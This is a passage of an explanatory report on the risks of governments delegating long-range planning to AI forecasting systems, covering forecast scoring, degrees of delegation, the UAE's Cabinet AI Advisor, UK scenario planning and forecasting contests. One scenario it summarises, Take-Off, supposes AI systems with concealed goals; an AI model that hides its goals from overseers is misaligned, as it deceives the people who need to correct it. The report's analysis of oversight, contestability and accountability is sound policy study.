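# Risks of governments delegating long-range planning to AI forecasting systems

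## Forecasts, plans and what it means to delegate planning

Long-range planning means committing money, land, law or institutions now for results about five to fifty years away. Governments plan railways, reservoirs, pensions and power stations this way, and they have long relied on forecasts such as population projections, traffic models, and estimates of growth and tax revenue. Officials have now begun to add artificial intelligence (AI) systems to these tools, and the United Arab Emirates has announced that an AI system would join its Cabinet as an advisory member. The question is how much these systems should decide, given that the realistic alternative is planning by officials and older models, which have serious failures of their own.

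### One railway, four kinds of statement

Suppose a government must decide whether to build a railway to a town of 40,000 people that has grown quickly for a decade. The line would take ten years to build and would run for fifty.

A forecast is a statement of how likely a future event or value is, ideally with a probability or a range. "There is a 70% chance that more than 60,000 people will live here in 2045" is a forecast. A conditional forecast gives the likelihood if somebody takes a stated action, such as 80% if a planned railway opens and 50% if it does not. People easily confuse the two. The 70% figure already depends on an assumption about whether the railway will open (with these numbers, a two-thirds chance), so it is of little use for deciding whether to build it. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues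 (2026) see this as one reason decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance tells them almost nothing about whether a particular action would change that chance.

A scenario is a description of a possible future that planners use to test a plan, without claiming that it is the likely one. For instance, the town's largest employer might leave while half of the remaining commuters start to work from home. *What climate scenarios are*, guidance from New Zealand's Ministry for the Environment, states that scenarios have no probabilities attached and that developing them does not involve picking out the most likely one.

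The plan is a commitment to build this line, on this route, with this money. It depends on things that no forecast contains, which Sarma and colleagues list as values, feasible options, constraints and tolerance for risk. They point out that two people who accept identical forecasts may still reach different conclusions. For example, a minister who cares most about poorer towns might build at 50%, while one who worries about public debt might refuse at 80%.

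### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance is well calibrated at that level if about seventy of them happen.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a 70% forecast:

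- the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- the event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Analysts average the score over many forecasts. The calibrated forecaster above would average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. Saying 90% about events that happen 70% of the time would worsen the average to 0.25, so forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they actually believe.

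Calibration alone is not enough to make forecasts useful for planning. If three in ten towns outgrow their railway stations, a forecaster who gives every town a 30% chance will be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between towns.

Long-range planning is difficult partly because of its long horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning whether it was right. Nobody can score a forecast for 2045 before 2045. Forecasts also become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. *Improving small area population projections* (2024), published by AHURI, Australia's housing research institute, reports this for the kind of local projection that a railway depends on. Conditional forecasts can never be fully scored. If the government builds the line, nobody will observe the town without it, so the half of the forecast that covers that case can't be checked.

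### What AI forecasting systems take in and put out

Statistical machine learning is the AI method most similar to what planners already use. A program finds patterns in tables of official data and extends them into the future. *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Machine Learning Methods* (Abdurakhmonov, 2026), written at the Central Bank of Uzbekistan, uses more than 170 economic indicators to forecast inflation and growth. For the railway, the inputs would be births, moves, jobs and house prices, and the output would be a population figure for each year.

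Rich data and new methods do not guarantee accurate predictions. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, ran a contest in which teams tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Twelve teams used government registers covering the whole population. The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and only 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did so. It used decision trees, a well-established technique, and did slightly better than a fine-tuned language model and a system trained on whole life histories. Accuracy barely improved beyond about 100,000 training cases, although some four million were available. Chance in conception and pregnancy explains part of the shortfall, but the organisers estimated that it still left considerable room to improve on the best score. A railway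 planner needs a total for the town, and individual errors partly cancel in a total, so the result does not show that population forecasts are unreliable, but it is a reason not to assume that a bigger database will make them accurate.

Language-model forecasting systems take a question in ordinary words, research it and return a probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model search the news independently, each choosing its next query based on what it has found, and each produces its own probability. A supervising model then looks for points on which the copies disagree and runs more searches to settle them. A last statistical step pushes the answer away from 50%, because language models often give something like 60% where 85% would be right. That error raises the expected Brier score,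 where lower is better, from 0.13 to 0.19. Such systems appeal to planners because they can use information that appears in no statistical table, such as a rumour that the town's biggest factory will close.

Simulations take in a description of people or firms and a proposed policy, and output the resulting behaviour. In the newest kind, a language model plays each person. *WhatIf* (2026) models 12,278 people at an outdoor graduation ceremony, each with a persona, a group and some knowledge of nearby events. When something changes, such as a new announcement, the language model chooses where each person goes and gives a reason. A railway simulation would be more like *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), which outlines a transport model that takes in a fare subsidy or a road charge and outputs each person's choice of car, train or bicycle. Analysts can check these choices against traffic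 counts. According to the paper, language models without memory struggle with routine behaviour, and commuting is mostly routine.

Of the three, simulations seem closest to what a planner needs because they answer conditional questions directly, but they are also the hardest to check. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, note that the usual test of comparing prediction with outcome does not work when the simulated policy was never carried out.

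### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system's output settle a planning choice, either formally or because nobody in practice departs from it. It comes in degrees. Take the 70% forecast for the town again:

| Degree | Role in the railway decision | What it takes to decide otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Background analysis | One figure among many in an annex | Nothing |
| A forecast beside others | Ministers see it next to the statistical office's figure and the town's own | Preferring another figure |
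| A default | Every department uses it unless it justifies a different one | A reason, given openly |
| A recommendation | The system proposes the action: build, on this route | Overruling the advice |
| An automatic trigger | Construction money flows once the probability reaches 70% | Changing the rule |

The order is rough. A recommendation that ministers routinely ignore delegates less than a default that nobody challenges.

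A weaker forecast can improve a stronger one when the two are combined, especially if they were made independently. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, put 4,974 questions to four openly available language models. Each question already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. The best model alone scored about 25% worse than the existing forecasts, but a weighted mixture of the models and the existing forecasts scored about 3% better than the existing forecasts alone. When the models saw the existing forecast before answering, their contribution roughly halved.

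Britain's budget is an example of relying on a forecast by default, though no AI is involved. The text of HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* before its February 2026 revision adopted the forecasts of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent public body, as the official ones. The government could disagree but had to explain itself to Parliament. Evidence to a UK Parliament committee describes this as relatively unusual, because in many countries the equivalent body comments on the official forecast or publishes a parallel one.

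The Dutch state pension has an automatic trigger. By law the pension age follows a life-expectancy forecast from the national statistics office, through a formula that the official gazette, the Staatscourant (2025), sets out:

V = 2/3 × (L − 20.64) − (P − 67)

L is the forecast remaining life expectancy at 65 in the year concerned, P is the pension age in the year before, and V is the calculated increase. The age goes up by three months once V reaches a quarter of a year. For 2028 the forecast was 21.05 years, V came to 0.27, and the age went up to 67 years and three months. The later forecast for 2030 was lower, at 20.96 years. A minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, acknowledged that on this figure the age would have stayed at 67. It did not come back down because the law rules out decreases, to provide certainty and keep the age from repeatedly rising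 and falling. The formula also takes no account of uncertainty in the forecast. Statistics Netherlands' *Forecast life expectancy for 65-year-olds in 2031 is 21 years* gives ranges as well as a central figure, and the wider range for 2031 runs from 19.41 to 22.83 years. Under the two-thirds rule, the pension ages implied by the two ends of that range differ by more than two years.

### Moving up without a decision

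The Dutch parliament chose its trigger and wrote it into law, but a system can also gain influence over plans without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a planning office runs a language-model system and prints its 70% forecast in an annex, marked provisional. Two years later the transport ministry's business case cites the annex because no other figure exists. Housing officials then set the town's building targets to match the business case. By then, an official who doubts the 70% has to reopen three documents, and the next forecasting model may well use the building targets as data. Luo and colleagues describe this mechanism for simulations, where an output that everyone acknowledges is imperfect enters the policy record, becomes a reference point, and ends up as the baseline for calibrating later models.

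Two ordinary pressures encourage governments to delegate planning to forecasters. Officials have to explain a departure from a forecast but not a decision to follow it, so cautious officials follow it. Organisations also stop maintaining capabilities they no longer use. According to the Institute for Government's *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)*, the Treasury does not produce its own forecasts, though the chancellor need not accept the OBR's. That freedom is worth less when the chancellor has no alternative forecast. One commentator, quoted in The Week's *How the Office for Budget Responsibility became a lightning rod for criticism*, complained that the OBR's predictions "indirectly set our taxes". The same article includes the fair defence that Parliament gave the OBR its powers and that chancellors still write the fiscal rules by which it judges them.

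### Four dangers

False neutrality is the appearance that a forecast is free of value choices when its questions, data and measures contain them. For example, a railway forecast that counts the minutes commuters would save, but omits the bus routes the line would eliminate, is biased towards building the line before any debate begins.

Forecasts can also change what they predict, because people act on them. Researchers call this performative prediction. If builders read that a town will grow and put up houses there, the town may grow because of the forecast. A forecast of packed trains may put off enough passengers that the trains aren't packed. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, calls self-fulfilling forecasts a critical risk of using very accurate forecasters, human or machine, in policy.

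A plan may become impossible to challenge. Contestability is the practical ability of affected people, legislators and courts to question a forecast and get the decision changed. It shrinks when outsiders cannot reconstruct the forecast, or when the developer, agency and minister blame one another. Officials who might have objected can also fail to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

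Power may also gather around whoever controls the forecast. Luo and colleagues warn that simulations turn political questions into technical ones, which moves authority from accountable policymakers to modelling teams and the parties that commission them.

All four can arise with human forecasters and spreadsheets. What AI changes, and by how much, is a matter for evidence.

### Scenario planning

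The main alternative to planning around one forecast is scenario planning, which looks for a plan that holds up tolerably across several different futures. For the town, that might mean buying the land for the line now, running buses along the route, and laying track only once the population passes an agreed level. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual approach "predict-then-act", in which planners rank futures by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the worst of the likely ones. Its cautionary example is the UK, where an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease, as happened with COVID-19.

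The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the British government published in June, applies the method to AI itself. Its five futures fall into three groups:

- AI progress slows. In Slow Burn the disruption is mild. In Open Frontier freely available models catch up with the best commercial ones, and misuse spreads.
- AI progress continues. In Augmented Growth people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy AI displaces large numbers of office workers, and the profits go mostly abroad.
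- AI progress takes off. In the one scenario here, Take-Off, systems surpass experts at nearly every cognitive task and some have concealed goals.

The UK government team built its five AI scenarios from six uncertainties, including capability, security, adoption and global cooperation, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every one. For the original 2023 set, two extremes on each of five uncertainties gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. The scenarios have no likelihoods attached, and they leave out any response by the UK government so that departments can try out their own. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), departments should test each plan against every scenario and ask whether their own proposal makes some scenarios more likely, a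 question that a single forecast seldom prompts.

Scenario planning has drawbacks. DPMC, the department that serves New Zealand's prime minister, warns that good scenarios take a lot of time and that readers can mistake them for predictions. The British foreword expresses the hope that the five scenarios will serve as a "shared baseline" across government, but a provisional forecast can also become a baseline if nobody keeps questioning it. Without probabilities, it is also hard to judge how much protection is worth buying. A railway that pays off in two scenarios out of five might be a good or bad investment, depending on how likely those two are. Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts to help structure the scenarios, without giving planners a single estimate to optimise around. Someone still has to choose the scenarios, and that choice affects what governments prepare for. Mengesha and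 colleagues note that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, and that the list of capabilities drawn from them was also weighted towards terrorism.

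## Where AI already takes part in government planning

Governments use AI much more to deal with the public and run their own offices than to make plans. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, covers 200 examples from 11 areas of government, including tax, procurement and the courts, in *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*. Public services and internal operations had the most uses. The OECD estimates that roughly 20 to 30% assist policymaking, about the same share as in two larger databases, one with nearly 1,500 uses in the European Union and one with about 700 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Even this share overstates the amount of planning, because the policymaking category includes software that sorts public comments on draft rules.

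About 30 of the 200 uses, or 15%, aim at better forecasting. Most predict conditions so that officials can position equipment in advance. Belgium forecasts slippery roads and sends out de-icing crews, and the Canadian province of Alberta forecasts where wildfires are likely. Helsinki's use is closer to long-range planning, though it is more a scenario exercise than a forecast. The city used UrbanistAI to draw alternative designs for streets it might close to cars, and residents and local businesses discussed the pictures.

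The OECD warns that its findings do not generalise to all government AI, because it relied on desk research, meetings with officials and examples that governments sent in. Some officials suggested that older, narrower systems are now so ordinary that people no longer report them as AI. If so, the count leaves out some of the models that planners have used longest.

### Economic and budget forecasts

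AI forecasts come closest to national plans in finance ministries. The OECD's *AI in public financial management* describes several systems. The last column of the table is a judgement, based on those descriptions, of where each system falls on the ladder of delegation.

| Country | System | Output | Likely degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Machine-learning model at the National Financial Management Authority | A forecast of gross domestic product (GDP), with a display of how each variable affected it | A forecast beside others |
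| South Korea | dBrain+, in use since 2022, which connects 63 systems at 46 institutions | Warnings of financial risk and live analysis of public spending | Background analysis |
| Indonesia | AI Financial Advisor (AIFA) | Live analysis of how well regional and local governments manage their money | Background analysis |
| Australia | Predictive tools at the veterans' affairs department | Yearly spending per person and expected years on benefits | A forecast that feeds budget estimates |
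| France | Tax agency's warning system for municipalities | A list of municipalities in or near financial difficulty | A recommendation about whom to help |

France has released the most detail. Its tax agency trained a model on four years of data to predict the fifth, and in 2022 tested it on 2,500 municipalities. The model flagged about 1,000 of them (40%) as facing financial difficulties, including about 170 that an older algorithm had not flagged. The agency would need to check what happened to those 170 to tell whether the new model catches trouble earlier or raises more false alarms.

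The OECD separates predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes, from prescriptive AI, which suggests how to respond. These correspond to the forecast and recommendation rungs of the ladder, and finance ministries have mostly kept to predictive AI. One reason is that the best-performing models are often the hardest to explain. The OECD says they improve accuracy but reduce fiscal transparency, and that some governments have preferred simpler models for that reason. Sweden's display of variables is an attempt to get both accuracy and transparency. Ministries also worry about who is accountable for a decision once a system has suggested it. In the OECD's judgement, AI has so far extended what budget offices were already doing but has not transformed it.

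### Tools for finding and comparing options

Britain's pilots use AI at an earlier stage of planning, when officials are still working out their options. Policy Atlas, a tool from the innovation charity Nesta, searches for research and for policies that other countries have tried, then summarises what it finds. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes a year of testing, which began with interviews and demonstrations in summer 2025. Next, 40 people at the health department and 10 at the Cabinet Office used the tool on live policy questions. More interviews followed, with former officials from the prime minister's office, the Treasury and other departments.

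Users mostly liked the tool. A research officer at the health department said it saved a great deal of time in finding evidence, but that understanding and weighing the evidence, which is where a planner's judgement comes in, took as long as before. The feedback is mostly impressions, collected by the organisation that built the tool, so it can't show whether ministers got better advice.

Policy Atlas belongs on the lowest rung, background analysis, but two of the uses Nesta has in mind sit higher. The tool would help central teams scrutinise departments' proposals and help the Treasury test what a spending bid will deliver. A former adviser to the prime minister also wanted a quick view of the evidence before commissioning work from a department. If officials drop an idea because of a summary, no specialist ever looks at it. The tool would then have settled the choice while still being described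 as background. Nesta itself has written of a gulf between the promise of AI and "our patchy public digital infrastructure".

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Innovation Authority unveils AI simulator for governments at OECD event*, the authority unveiled a simulator for comparing policy choices in December 2026 in Paris, alongside the OECD.AI Index, which helps countries assess their progress in AI. The simulator produces conditional forecasts by estimating what would change if the government spent its money differently. It tests AI policies, but nothing in the article indicates that AI runs the simulator itself.

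The tool's designer, Assaf Horowitz, says it also showed private companies that Israeli industry wanted more data centres. He says this contributed to four operators announcing plans to acquire 200,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, by 2030. This is his claim about his own product, but if he is right, the tool's estimate of demand helped bring about investment that will later seem to confirm the estimate.

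### The United Arab Emirates

In its announced plans, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone further than any of these governments, starting with legislation. In April 2025 the Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the office will use AI to connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, administrative procedures and public services. The system will track the daily effects of laws on people and the economy, monitor legislation abroad and regularly suggest amendments. This counts as recommendation on the ladder, since somebody still has to adopt the amendments. But before the system can track a law's effects, somebody has to decide which effects count. A rent cap might look successful judged by what tenants pay but harmful judged by the number of new flats. The official account does not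 include the measures the system will use.

Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid launches new strategic planning cycle* reports that in July 2025 the UAE government cut its planning cycle from five years to three for 38 federal bodies and made AI and forecasting tools part of the method. Three years is too short to count as long-range planning, but the plans are meant to deliver a national vision for 2031, which Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet, reviews national achievements* describes as the first ten-year agenda of a plan running to 2071. The shorter cycle is an improvement for anyone who relies on forecasts, because planners find out within one cycle whether a three-year forecast was right and can correct the next plan.

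The AI adviser in the Cabinet drew the most attention. In June 2025 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, of a ministerial council and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* quotes him as saying it would "conduct immediate analyses of their decisions" and provide technical advice. The trade newsletter Middle East AI News reported that the system was first tried successfully in Cabinet meetings. Success could mean that ministers found the system helpful or that its analysis turned out to be correct.

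There is little evidence of what the system did once it joined. The Dubai Media Office account of a Cabinet meeting in January 2026, the month the system was due to start, lists senior attendees and does not mention the system. The omission proves little, because the list also leaves out most ministers.

#### From advice to "autonomous" decisions

In April 2026 the government adopted a much broader aim, to move half of its sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a chain of tasks without a person directing each step. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister as saying that the purpose is "autonomous execution and decision-making" and that the government will assess ministers and heads of agencies partly on how fast they adopt the new standards. Ministers could adopt a system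 quickly and still overrule it, but those appraised on adoption have a reason not to do so often.

According to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026), Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, told officials in May that the project aims to make complex decisions ten times faster and to improve their accuracy and quality by 100%. AI-powered strategies would undergo continuous analysis, testing and updating. The target comes with no measure of accuracy. Officials can measure speed the same week, but the accuracy of a decision about a port or a power station may take twenty years to become clear, so a government that pursues both targets will probably get the speed long before it learns about the accuracy. Continuous updating also makes it harder to object to a plan, because the plan may have changed by the time a critic has read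 it.

In August the government launched the part of the project that deals with strategic planning, foresight and policy. Al Jundi's *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support Decision-Making* gives its leading principle as "humans lead and Agentic AI enables", which is hard to reconcile with autonomous decision-making. Perhaps the April phrase refers to routine services and the August principle to strategy, but neither announcement makes that distinction.

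#### The Cabinet AI Advisor

On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved the system that matters most for delegation. The Cabinet AI Advisor consists of 32 specialised AI advisers. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* explains how it is supposed to work:

- It analyses the policies, programmes and legislation that come before the Cabinet.
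- It assesses the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each.
- It compares them with practice abroad and with national priorities.
- It makes recommendations, using an approved set of inputs and sources.
- It follows up on decisions and their implementation, 24 hours a day.

The National also reports that the Advisor links each new subject to relevant past Cabinet decisions and presents a final recommendation. This puts the system on the recommendation rung, one below an automatic trigger.

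At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions "within a governed framework", with support from agentic AI and the Advisor, so that work continues without interruption and decisions come quickly. The software might only draft the text of decisions that ministers have already made and send it round for signature. The system could also allow some decisions to go out between meetings with little discussion, which would bring it close to an automatic trigger. The difference depends on which decisions qualify and whether a minister has to approve each one or only refrain from objecting, but the announcement does not include these rules.

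The official accounts of the Advisor also contain no error rates or evaluation. They do not identify the underlying models or the people who approve the list of sources. Nor do they explain who outside the Cabinet may see a recommendation, or how a company, a town or a citizen could dispute one. The stated principles are confidentiality and cybersecurity, which protect the system from outsiders. The rules for the wider project may contain more detail. The Cabinet approved a federal framework for that project in May, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.

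Cabinets everywhere receive confidential advice, and no government publishes error rates for its senior officials. One difference from AI advice is that ministers who doubt an official can ask how sure she is, who disagreed with her and what she got wrong last time, and then ask somebody else. Thirty-two AI advisers using the same approved sources may not provide thirty-two independent opinions. Their link to past decisions could help by exposing contradictions between policies, but it could also make earlier choices the standard for judging new ones.

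Some of the people closest to the programme have raised the same concern. Al Bayan's Arabic report *خبراء إماراتيون* ("Emirati experts", 2026) quotes members of a national training scheme who insist that the Advisor will not replace human decisions. One of them, who works on AI policy and regulation, wants clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability as its role grows. Another expects the next stage to go beyond helping leaders decide, with AI agents breaking a goal into tasks, monitoring progress and identifying when further action might be necessary.

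The approach is already spreading within the country. In September, the Executive Council of Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, used an agentic AI platform in a meeting for the first time. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that AI tools shaped the discussion of major public programmes, and that the crown prince approved an expansion of the emirate's Liveability Strategy. In November, the federal Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run their own agents. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 17 partners have joined, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. The government could become dependent on these suppliers.

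### The case for using AI: how planning fails without it

Laura Gilbert, who ran the British government's Incubator for AI at 10 Downing Street and now works on AI for government at the Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford, begins her case for using AI in policymaking by describing how policy is ordinarily made. In *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026), she recalls seeing policy made overnight, more than once, by "four blokes from the same school" with pizza and beer. In her account, ministers arrive with confident views, and nobody in the room has the standing to correct a misunderstanding. She thinks policies almost always fail because of questions that nobody asked, especially of the people who would have to carry them out.

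Her main example is the reform of the probation service, which supervises offenders in the community, in England and Wales. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice launched Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion programme that gave low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them partly by results. The ministry ran no pilot, and probation staff objected. Reoffending data takes two years to arrive, and officials could not attribute a change to any one provider, so nobody could properly measure the results the contracts paid for. In 2016 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that the payment model could not work.

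The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, which more than cancelled the gain. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers another £467 million.

This is a serious point against anyone who compares AI with an ideal planning process. The case is less clear as an argument for AI forecasting, because the ministry already had a very large forecast and went ahead with the programme anyway. An AI system could have produced a better estimate, but it would have faced the same two-year wait for data, and the people who wanted the reform could have ignored its warnings as they ignored those of probation staff. If an AI system sent every minister a written objection, it might be harder to dismiss than one from a junior official, but that depends on how people respond to machine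 advice.

Gilbert's second example fits the tools better. In 2022 the same ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". She writes that nobody had established that the public held any view on the word, and that the people deciding had presumably not read some sixty years of research on how labels affect offenders. She concedes she can find no clean causal study showing that "resident" reduces reoffending. A good process, she argues, would have found the research, weighed it, admitted its limits and decided in the open. Policy Atlas speeds up finding the research. People still have to do the rest, and Gilbert takes a similar view. Her interview with Ula Rutkowska of Apolitical, a network for public servants, presents AI as a way to help officials, not to replace the human side of government.

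One disastrous reform can't show how often officials fail. Advocates naturally choose bad cases, so a fair comparison needs the record of ordinary forecasts, good and bad, over many years.

### Announcements and pilots as evidence

An official announcement is good evidence of what a government wants and of the formal position it gives a system, but poor evidence of results. When the UAE created its Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025, the official announcement promised that the AI system would speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. By September 2026, Middle East AI News was reporting that the initiative had "successfully accelerated legislative processes by up to 70 percent". The article contains no measurement to support this, and a note at the end discloses that AI helped to write and edit it. The gain may be real, but a reader who first saw the figure in 2026 would take it for a finding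 and might well use it in the next business case.

Pilots provide better evidence, but on a narrower question. A pilot with fifty users in two British departments can show that a tool saves time and that officials want to keep it. It can't show much about long-range plans, because it ends years before their consequences arrive. Officials may also check the tool's work more carefully during a trial because they know it is new, then check less once it has been right for a few months.

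The most useful record would log each recommendation, what ministers did with it and what happened afterwards. Without the outcomes, a log showing that the UAE's ministers accepted 98% of the Advisor's recommendations could mean that the advice was excellent or that nobody was reading it critically.

In an episode of the podcast AI Pioneers, Gilbert describes how the British incubator built trust by sharing its code, evaluations and failures. A cabinet could not publish everything, since the matters before it are often secret, but it could publish how the system performed on past decisions whose outcomes are already publicly known.

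## Forecasting contests: how accurate AI is, and how far ahead

Forecasting contests keep a public record of scored forecasts, which the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor and the British pilots lack. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. No contest has yet scored a language-model forecaster on questions that take decades to resolve, though railways and pension laws depend on what happens over decades.

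### How a contest works

Organisers need a question precise enough that nobody can dispute the answer afterwards. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, use the example of whether SpaceX will launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. Forecasters may use only what people knew by the question date, 12 December 2023. The outcome became known on the resolution date, 14 March 2024. Each forecaster gives a probability, and the organisers score it once the outcome is known.

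Some contests use the Brier score. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs contests for people and for bots (AI forecasting programs), uses the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is:

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the two sides did equally well. If the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 70%, the bots score −15. If the bots gave it 1% and the professionals 10%, the bots score −230. Confident mistakes lower the score so much that a few surprises can determine the result of a season.

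### The latest results

The Metaculus Cup is a season-long contest with new questions every week. Bots may enter but can't win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in a contest that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). A year earlier, the best AI entrant, from the British start-up Mantic, came eighth on a set of 60 events (NDTV, *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition*, 2025).

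The Cup is an imprecise test of forecasting skill because many entrants answer only a few questions, while a bot can keep answering. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such placings to exhibition results, although he works with Preseen, one of the companies that did well. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. Among the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions, it was also 33rd, in the bottom half.

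Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, described in its *FutureEval Spring Results*, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It chose the bot team based on results on the other questions, so that no bot would be selected for getting lucky on the shared ones.

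*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time (p = 0.935). That p-value implies that the contest could not rule out a true advantage of about six points for either side.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
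| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For four seasons the bots showed no clear improvement relative to the professionals, and then most of the gap between them closed in less than a year. A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, and −0.26 means about 0.26% more.

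These are team results, and a ministry might buy only one system. Metaculus found that the top bot scored −4.51 by itself in spring, compared with −1.25 for the team of ten. Professionals also still do better individually. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots did not help. All 274 together scored −12.08, perhaps because weak bots drag down the median and many bots share the same errors.

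#### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified as unusually accurate in earlier contests. Its organisers generate some questions automatically from data series, such as economic statistics and conflict records, and take others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

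Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives later scores on the benchmark's index, where guessing earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, the average ordinary person 62.8, and standard language models a little over 61. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. Harford points out that even the superforecasters are closer to guessing than to perfection, though much of their distance from perfection is due to chance that no forecaster could remove. For example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 70% would score only 54.

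The human predictions in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected them from superforecasters. It adjusts statistically for the difficulty of newer questions, a method it admits grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that every claim of parity therefore rests on a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm, so it has a commercial reason to object, but the institute, its rival, agrees on this point. In spring 2026, Good Judgment's earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put superforecasters ahead of the best AI on market questions, with Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, but by July an AI system ranked first.

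The objection in *The copier line* matters more for planning. An entrant could do well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the current market price, which the benchmark shows to entrants and which a crowd of people has already worked out. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench has ranked, 442 scored worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. Nobody runs a market on a town's population in 2045, so a planner's system would have no price to copy.

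Even so, AI forecasting has made real progress, sooner than the people tracking it expected. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model at a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081, with models improving by about 0.016 a year. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary chatbots trail the specialised systems by only about six months. He also notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so with AI a ministry could soon afford a good forecast for each of its projects, which it never could before.

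### Months and decades

| Forecast | Time until the answer is known |
|---|---|
| Metaculus spring 2026 contest | Under five months |
| Metaculus Cup, autumn 2026 season | About four months at most |
| ForecastBench main ranking | A system can appear 50 days after entering |
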